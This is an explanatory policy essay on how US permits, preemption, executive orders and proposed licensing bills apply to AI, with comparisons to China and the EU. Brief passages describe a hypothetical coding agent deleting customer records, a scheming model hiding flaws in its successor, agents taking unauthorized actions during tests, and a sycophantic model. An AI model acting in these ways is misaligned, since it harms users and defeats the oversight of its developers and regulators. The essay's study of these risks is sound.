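In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a state board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates is immune from antitrust law only if it carries out a clear state policy and the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not compete in the market. Six of the dental board's eight members were practicing dentists. When other businesses began whitening teeth for less, the board sent at least 47 letters telling them to stop. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated this as an illegal attempt to shut out competitors, and the board replied that antitrust law doesn't apply to a state.

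A medical board would run the same risk if its doctors wrote to pharmacies telling them to refuse renewals from an AI system. In a similar dispute over telemedicine, Teladoc sued the Texas medical board in 2015 over a rule that generally required doctors to examine patients in person before prescribing. A judge blocked the rule and rejected the board's claim to immunity. The board later dropped its appeal, and in 2017 the legislature changed the law.

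Even if a board loses immunity, the company still has to prove that the board unreasonably restrained competition, and a board with good evidence of danger to patients should have a strong defense. The board can also avoid most of the risk by leaving the final decision to someone else. Utah's medical board only advises a state division, and Pennsylvania's board took its complaint about Character.AI to a court. North Carolina's dentists could also have gone to court.

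### How a state overrules a city

Preemption means that a higher level of government's law displaces a lower level's. A state's power to preempt city laws can be absolute. In *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907), the Supreme Court held that the federal Constitution lets a state enlarge, reduce or abolish a city's powers as it likes. Many state constitutions protect some local self-government, but usually not against state laws on matters that concern the whole state, such as roads.

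How much authority a city keeps depends on the wording of the state law. Texas cities can't regulate how automated vehicles operate, but that doesn't clearly stop a city from closing a street beside a school to all cars at certain hours. Such a closure is less targeted than a condition on one robotaxi company, since it also inconveniences parents and neighbors.

A city has more freedom when it acts as an owner, but federal law still limits it. In *American Trucking Associations v. City of Los Angeles* (2013), the city's port made trucking companies sign agreements about parking and placards before they could enter. The Supreme Court held that federal law overrode those terms because the port had backed them with criminal penalties, which a private landlord couldn't do. The same federal statute limits local rules on the routes and services of companies that carry goods. San Francisco's airport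 bars driverless vehicles from moving commercial goods on its property, and a delivery company might use the ruling to challenge that clause. The airport could answer that it was acting as a landlord or protecting safety, but neither defense would fit well if its aim was to protect delivery drivers' jobs.

### How federal law overrules a state

Three older federal statutes matter most to the permits that AI companies need.

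| Activity | What federal law can displace | What states mostly keep | Leading case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | State standards for a feature that a federal vehicle standard already covers | Licensing, traffic law and where cars may drive | *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) |
| Medical AI | Extra state requirements for the safety or effectiveness of a device | Who may practice medicine | *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) |
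| Data centers | State control of wholesale power prices and interstate transmission | Retail electricity, power plants and land use | *Hughes v. Talen Energy* (2016) |

For cars, a state standard must be identical to any federal standard on the same aspect of performance. In *Geier*, the Supreme Court went further and blocked a lawsuit over a car without a driver's airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of protection. Traditionally, the federal government regulates the car's design and states regulate the driver. Software blurs that division because it is part of the car and also drives it. California's requirement for a two-way voice link concerns equipment, so a federal equipment standard could displace it fairly easily. An order to stay off freeways resembles a restriction on a driver's license and is much less likely to be displaced.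 If federal regulators adopted a standard for how cars must respond to construction cones, California could no longer require a stricter one, but it might still decide when a company whose cars kept failing could use its roads.

How much federal medical-device law limits states depends on how the FDA reviewed the product. In *Riegel*, the Court held that a patient couldn't sue over a balloon catheter under state rules that would have required a safer design, because the catheter had gone through the FDA's most demanding review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had let such claims proceed against a device that the FDA cleared because it was similar to one already on sale. Most AI devices have gone through that easier review, which leaves states more room to regulate them. Even when a device is fully approved, a medical board could probably still discipline a doctor who followed the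 device's advice carelessly, because the board would be judging the doctor's conduct rather than the device.

In *Hughes*, the Court held that Maryland had intruded on federal authority over wholesale pricing by guaranteeing a new power plant a price different from the one it earned in a federally supervised auction. A large-load tariff is less likely to be struck down on this ground because it sets the terms of a retail sale. State authority is less certain when a data center connects directly to interstate transmission lines. In October 2025, the US energy secretary asked the federal energy regulator to write rules for connecting users of more than 20 megawatts to those lines. The more such rules cover, the less a state commission can decide about collateral or who pays for an upgrade.

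### The executive order on state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an order against what he called "excessive State regulation" of AI. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he instead told federal officials to use lawsuits, grant money and proposed legislation:

- The attorney general was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy.
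- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws and, as far as federal law allowed, deny the states on the list some of their remaining broadband money. Other agencies were to consider attaching similar terms to their grants.
- Two federal commissions were to look for ways to override state laws through their existing powers, one through a national standard for AI disclosures and the other through the federal ban on deceptive business practices.
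- White House advisers were to draft a bill to preempt conflicting state laws.

The order has exceptions for child safety, for AI computing and data center infrastructure, and for states' own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions limit only what the advisers could propose to Congress, so the task force could still sue over a law in any of these areas. The data center exception does not cover "generally applicable permitting reforms", so the advisers could propose a national limit on how long a county may take to approve a building.

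In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) joined a lawsuit in which xAI was challenging Colorado's 2024 AI law. It argued that the state violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences between racial groups or between the sexes, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's announcement did not mention the task force, though the intervention could well have been a product of the president's order. By then the Commerce Department's list was more than a month overdue. (The department created another group in November 2026, but its job is to coordinate enforcement involving AI, as Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reported.)

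No court has ruled on the argument against Colorado. The state agreed, under an order both sides requested, not to enforce the law until 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's request to block it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* explains that xAI doesn't have to file that request until the state has finished its rules, and that a replacement law would count. The legislature then passed one. LawFuel reads the pause as covering the new law too. If so, companies may face no state enforcement for some time after the new law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

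The Justice Department took a more favorable view of state power in Mississippi. In June, it tried to end the NAACP's lawsuit over xAI's turbines, arguing that the state was responsible for any permits and had "decided no permit was required" (Daly and Condon, 2026, *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit*). So far, the administration has respected a state's authority over permits where the state required little, which is weak evidence of how it would treat a demanding condition.

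Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

### Are permits safer than AI laws?

Congress could settle much of this by statute but had not done so as of early December 2026. In March, the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group said the draft bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

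Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026), the bill would bar new state requirements on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still apply general laws and regulate the companies and people who use AI. In November Trahan proposed rewriting the bill so that federal law would set a minimum and stricter state laws would survive. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves the prospects for that version.

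The FTC has meanwhile tried to base preemption on existing law. In July it asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement doesn't bind courts, so the theory will matter only if judges accept it.

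Permit conditions are less exposed to this campaign than AI statutes are. Most of them govern the use of AI in a particular trade or place, which the FRONTIER Act would leave to the states. States have also long regulated roads, medicine and land, and judges are often reluctant to assume that Congress meant to take such powers away. The National Law Review suggests that Utah's agreements might even satisfy the administration's wish for light oversight, since they relax rules that would otherwise apply.

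The protection is incomplete. The president's order does not define "State AI law", so an official could apply the term to California's driverless car rules. If Congress barred states from requiring incident reports from developers, Waymo, which develops the system it operates, could argue that the ban covered California's reporting requirement. The state would reply that it was regulating a transport service. The result would depend on how Congress defined a developer.

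The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 prevents federal statutes from overriding state insurance law unless those statutes deal specifically with insurance. But the Act does not protect state insurance law from constitutional challenges. If a court accepted the Justice Department's equal protection argument against Colorado's AI law, insurers could use the same argument against the state's separate rule requiring them to test their models for unfair discrimination.

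The older federal statutes are more likely to conflict with permit conditions than with most AI laws. A general duty to disclose the use of AI seldom conflicts with a vehicle standard or the regulation of wholesale electricity prices, but a detailed condition on a car or a medical device could easily conflict with federal requirements. The risk increases as an agency specifies more about the product itself.

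### Is the permit power a racket?

Richard Epstein thought courts allowed agencies far too much leeway. In a 1995 article, *The Permit Power Meets the Constitution*, he described permitting as "a complete inversion of the proper distribution of power within a legal system" (quoted in Biber and Ruhl). Someone who wants to stop an activity must ordinarily show that it will do harm. Under a permit system, the applicant has to persuade the agency, which can stop the project by doing nothing. An applicant losing money every month may accept an unreasonable demand because fighting it would take longer. Epstein would have limited the permit power more closely to harms that neighbors can already sue over, such as pollution drifting onto their land.

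AI companies may recognize this description. Waymo waited 198 days for permission to charge for rides in its newest California areas, and nobody had to compensate it or its would-be passengers for the delay. A company that will need the same agency's approval next year also has a reason not to sue over a doubtful condition this year, so some bad conditions may survive unchallenged. The Supreme Court takes part of this worry seriously, at least for land. In *Sheetz*, it cited an earlier book by Epstein while explaining when a government may make an owner choose between accepting a condition and giving up the project.

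Biber and Ruhl accept that the permit power is vast, open to abuse and neglected by scholars. They consider most of the rest of Epstein's critique a caricature, because agencies can choose from many kinds of permit. Their main remedy is the general permit, which lets anyone who meets published terms go ahead and so gives officials little chance to withhold approval until they get a favor.

Other lawyers disagreed about how well this works. In *Comment on The Permit Power Revisited*, Benn and Fewell (2016), both former senior officials in the federal water office, welcomed the shift toward general permits as "the wave of the future" but still expected individual permits to work best for pollution sources that could do more harm. In *General Permits*, Sapp, Lipscomb and Burdette (2016) did not dispute the theory but argued that agencies such as the Army Corps of Engineers often abuse general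 permits in practice. Two of the three worked for the Southern Environmental Law Center, which now opposes xAI's turbines.

General permits already cover about 95 percent of the sources in the main federal water pollution program. But a general permit's standard terms can rule out a better idea. A power plant in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was heating the Charles River with its wastewater. Under an individually negotiated permit, it sent steam across the river to heat buildings in Boston, which cut the pollution, earned the plant money and made cooling towers unnecessary. An AI company with an unusual safety system might similarly prefer to negotiate its own permit.

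Epstein's preferred limit would work badly for driverless cars or prescribing software. A court can forbid an imminent harm only if somebody knows about it, and the company usually holds the evidence. A permit makes the company share that evidence before it operates. His complaint about delay is harder to answer, because courts rarely compensate anyone for an ordinary wait. A legislature could set deadlines and let applicants ask a judge to order a decision when the agency misses one. Automatic approval after a missed deadline would be riskier. The Corps can reasonably use it for small wetland projects, but an overworked DMV could miss a deadline without having established that a new driving system is safe.

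## Which AI systems and risks do existing permits miss?

Existing permits apply to AI only when it takes on an activity that already required permission, so they miss some of the most widely used systems and some of the most serious risks. For example, a patient in Utah can renew a blood pressure drug through Doctronic, which the state has examined and still monitors. The same patient could ask a general-purpose chatbot whether to keep taking the drug, and the chatbot's maker wouldn't need permission to let it answer, because sending a renewal to a pharmacy requires a license but talking about medicine generally doesn't.

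### Coding agents and open models

Coding agents write and run programs with little supervision. People don't need a license to write software, so these agents don't either. Suppose a clothing store asks an agent to tidy its website and the agent deletes a year of customer orders. The store might be able to sue, but no agency would have decided beforehand which files the agent could touch or whether a person had to approve deletions. If the store were an insurer, an insurance commissioner could at least have asked about those limits.

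Open-weight models are harder still to cover. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with a suitable computer can run a copy. A permit relies on a holder who can report incidents, fix faults and stop operating when told to. A regulator can easily find a hospital that runs an open model and set conditions on its use, but someone running the same model at home has no permit to lose and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Prosecutors can charge that person with a crime if they commit one, but nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

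### Choices a developer makes once

A model's abilities and tendencies come mostly from its training, and every product built on the model inherits them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer's choice of training data and safety measures determines whether a model can generate sexual imagery of children. But a permit usually binds only the deployer, in one place and one trade.

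Suppose a developer trains a model to agree with whatever its user suggests. A clinic's product built on that model might then support a patient's decision to stop taking a drug, and an insurer's might confirm an adjuster's bad guess. If they noticed the problem, the medical board and the insurance commissioner could each get one product fixed, but neither could order the developer to retrain the model. Insurance regulators already face this limit with insurers' vendors.

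Schwab and colleagues measured how far sector rules reach in twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, Brazil, India and Japan. They left out the United States and China, where companies build the most capable models. They found 101 laws, guidance documents, strategies and bills that dealt with general-purpose AI, 25 of which covered a single sector, such as finance or health. Those 25 documents contained 97 of the 382 provisions.

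| Sector provisions on general-purpose AI | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 97 |
| Directed at the company that provides the AI | 25 |
| Call for an assessment of the model itself | 4 |
| Call for an assessment of the model itself and are enforceable | 0 |

Of the four provisions on assessing models, three came from Singapore and one from Britain. All the enforceable sector provisions applied to systems already running inside organizations that a regulator supervised. Half the jurisdictions had no sector rules on general-purpose AI.

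The same study shows why governments still use this approach. Financial regulators had issued only guidance, which created no statutory duties, yet the researchers judged 15 of its 21 provisions enforceable. A bank that ignores the guidance can expect to be questioned at its next inspection, and in the United Arab Emirates it risks its license. Regulators can therefore use existing licenses to enforce guidance that no legislature has voted on, but only against companies that hold a license.

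A strict regulator may influence a product well beyond its own territory. After California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, for example, the company also stopped its freeway rides in Arizona, Florida and Texas. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether this will happen with AI models. A developer can sell the same model everywhere and, at little cost, write extra safety documents only for the countries that demand them. But if a country demands a change to the model itself, maintaining two versions may cost more than using the improved one everywhere. Conditions on a model's behavior are therefore more likely to spread than conditions on paperwork.

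### Harms that fall to no single agency

If people had 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, and one in 100,000 led someone to do something dangerous, there would be 1,000 such cases a day. A state with 1 percent of the users would have about ten a day, and officials would hear of few of them. Each case would look isolated, and the state would have no permit under which to demand the company's records.

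Even in countries with rules on reporting AI incidents, the same fault could appear in a bank, a hospital and a school without anyone connecting the three cases. Every reporting duty that Schwab and colleagues found requires one organization to report on its own system, and none creates a body to combine the reports.

Reporting rules written for other subjects leave further gaps. Data protection authorities collect reports of leaked personal data, and financial crime agencies collect reports of suspicious payments. If an AI system gave thousands of people bad advice without causing a leak, a suspicious payment or a service outage, its operator might not have to tell anyone. India's 2025 guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents, with no penalties for reporting. It could bring together cases that now go to different agencies or to none.

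The problem is worse across borders. A swindler in one country may use a model from a second country to deceive people in a third. The police there can investigate the fraud, but their government has to deal with models that are, in the study's words, "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax".

### Inside the laboratory

AI companies use their most capable models themselves before anyone else can, often to write the code and run the experiments that produce the next model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, found almost no rules for this practice, which it called internal deployment. Its main concern was scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. A scheming model that helped build its successor could hide flaws in it, exposing everyone who later used the successor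 to them.

Testing can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and two developers each disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorized actions against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded 19 such events in ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. California requires a permit to test a driverless car even with a person at the wheel, but no agency requires a comparable permit to test an AI agent that can reach the internet.

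Other dangerous industries answer to regulators long before they sell anything. Stix and colleagues reviewed the US rules.

| Activity | What US law requires first |
|---|---|
| Possessing agents such as the Ebola virus or anthrax bacteria | Federal registration, based on security, biosafety and incident response plans and a security check by the attorney general |
| Testing a new pesticide | An experimental use permit from the EPA, which considers earlier toxicity tests |
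| Trying out a new chemical on a limited market | An EPA exemption, based on evidence that the trial poses no unreasonable risk, with the maximum quantity and number of people stated |
| Researching a new chemical in small quantities | No permit, but the company must assess the health risks and warn anyone who may be exposed |

These rules are stricter for activities that could hurt more people. A laboratory can work with a few grams of a new chemical without asking the EPA, and the agency generally presumes that pesticide trials on ten acres or less don't need a permit. A similar rule for AI might allow ordinary experiments without permission but require it before a company lets a powerful model act on the open internet or change the code that trains its successor.

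Permits for dangerous germs are only a partial model for AI permits. The government can list those germs by name because scientists already know what they do. A developer often can't tell what a new model is capable of until people have used it, so a rule that banned all use without a permit would also ban the tests needed to get one. Regulators would have to allow testing in a sealed environment first. They would also need to know that the model existed, since a company can train one without telling anybody.

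Stix and colleagues recommended that companies test models for scheming before internal use, restrict who can use them, and give an independent board the final decision, but they did not propose a permit. They also examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and Europe, and found that "deploy" could in most cases cover more than public or commercial release. Some existing laws might therefore already cover internal use, if a regulator or court read them that way.

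### Do companies choose the most lenient state?

In the clearest case, Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco in December 2016 without the permit California required. The DMV revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona, whose governor welcomed the company and criticized California's regulation. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators mainly blamed the safety driver, who had been watching a phone, but they listed Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor. A California permit might not have prevented the death, because testing under it would also have relied on a safety driver.

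Waymo opened its first public driverless service in the Phoenix area in 2020, almost three years before California let it charge for such rides. It then spent years satisfying California's two agencies. A large enough market can draw companies into a strict state, though they may start in one with looser rules.

The evidence in medicine is weaker. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company picked Utah partly because the state had the "most mature AI sandbox" and officials who were collaborative and interested in data. The company has also talked to regulators in Arizona, and its other co-founder pointed out that Texas and Wyoming have programs like Utah's. Most states offer no legal way to do what Doctronic does, however safely, so its search for states that will allow its product doesn't show that it is looking for the weakest safeguards.

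A lenient state does less damage when its own residents bear the risk. Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients in Utah, and other states can watch the results before deciding whether to allow it. By contrast, air pollution from xAI's turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, crosses into Tennessee. Mississippi's leniency may not be why xAI chose Southaven, since officials in Memphis had also let the company run turbines without a permit. A state-level license for AI models would be especially easy to avoid, because a developer can train a model in one state and offer it in all the others within minutes.

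### A federal review without a license

The White House has moved partway toward controlling model releases without a new law. In a June 2026 executive order, it invited developers to give security agencies up to 30 days of early access to their most capable models. The order gave the government no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

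In July, CNBC reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies and agencies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that the White House doesn't approve releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had finalized its testing framework in August but had not published it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

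This arrangement is harder to enforce than a permit because no statute forbids a company to release a model without the review. It is also less fair because a company that the government asks to wait has no clear decision to challenge in court. The government can still pressure AI companies because they want its contracts and goodwill.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a separate accord with the White House in September. In December they agreed to deadlines for carrying it out, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to hire an outside auditor and form an internal safety team by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for its technical controls by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

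### Bills that would license models

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, 2026, would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this would in effect formalize what the administration already does. A statute would still be an improvement, because companies and the public could read the rules.

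Approval before release suits open-weight models particularly well, since an agency can't do much after the weights are public. But if the requirement covered only release, a developer that didn't get approval could keep using the model internally. It might have more reason to do so, because it couldn't earn money by selling access.

Under a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. The models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. A federal center could also limit how quickly a company's models gained new capabilities and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues concluded that these powers would let the center ban fully automated AI research. The MONITOR Act and the revised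 FRONTIER Act would have independent organizations test models instead. All three bills would let the government block dangerous models, but the FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards.

Other proposals would require less than a license. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. That would help with models on a company's own servers, but not with copies of an open model. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the same federal center track AI systems that develop new models, according to Representative Whitesides's office. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms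 to disclose how they use AI* (2026). Disclosure would be a useful first step toward a permit for internal use, because an agency needs to know about the work to write sensible conditions for it.

### What China requires

China already has something close to a license. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in effect since August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, the company waits for the regulator to accept the registration before it launches. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 services. Products that use a registered model can go through a simpler local process, so the government doesn't examine the model again for each product.

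A 2024 technical document gives companies numerical tests for their models. Companies draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. The last requirement prevents a model from passing by refusing everything.

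These tests mostly concern what a model says, including whether it contradicts "core socialist values". They reveal little about whether it would deceive its developer or break into a computer. The measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they don't cover internal use. An American version that tested political content would almost certainly violate the First Amendment.

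The European Union requires developers of the most capable AI models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, though it doesn't require approval before release. None of the other jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

### Objections to licensing models

Licenses could protect large AI companies from competition. The White House framework is an early example. Big developers have read its rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A coalition from the left and right has asked the government to publish the rules. Publishing them would remove the unfair part of the advantage, but a small company would still find a long review harder to afford.

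The usual reply is to exempt small companies. The July version of the FRONTIER Act required audits only for developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Representative Obernolte's office argued that such limits let "smaller innovators" avoid unnecessary red tape. A $10 million review would add 1 percent to a $1 billion budget, which is unlikely to decide who can compete. But a spending limit can miss a dangerous model built cheaply, and the cost of training a model to a given level of ability tends to fall. An agency would need the power to cover a cheaper model when tests showed it was just as capable.

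A harder objection is that there is no agreed test for whether a general-purpose model is safe. In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposed scoring each use of an AI system from 0 to 100 on five subjects, including alignment and human control, and approving it only if the lowest score met a threshold. This rule sensibly stops a company from making up for poor human control with excellent record-keeping. But researchers have no reliable way to score alignment, so the formula would make an uncertain judgment look precise.

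A license could rest partly on things officials can check now, such as whether a company protects its weights from theft, keeps records of what its models do internally, and can shut a model down quickly. Officials can also test for specific dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, although a model that fails to show an ability in a test may still have it. Outside evaluators currently work under voluntary arrangements and often get days rather than weeks with a model, according to Schwab and colleagues. A licensing law could guarantee them more time.

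Delay is the drawback users would notice most. If a company released a new model every 90 days, a 30-day review could take up a third of the cycle, and a useful model might reach hospitals or programmers a month late. Reviewers could shorten the wait by starting while the company was still testing. An agency could also save full reviews for large jumps in ability and require only a notice for minor updates. Open-weight releases deserve the longer review because a company can't recall weights that people have downloaded, while it can correct a mistake with a model on its own servers in an afternoon.

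The SAFE AI Act could also take effect too late, since most of its requirements would start 18 months after passage, by which time developers might have replaced their models several times. The draft partly addresses this delay by letting the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. That power would be most useful if companies also had to start reporting on their internal models at once, because the secretary can't halt a model that nobody outside the company knows about.
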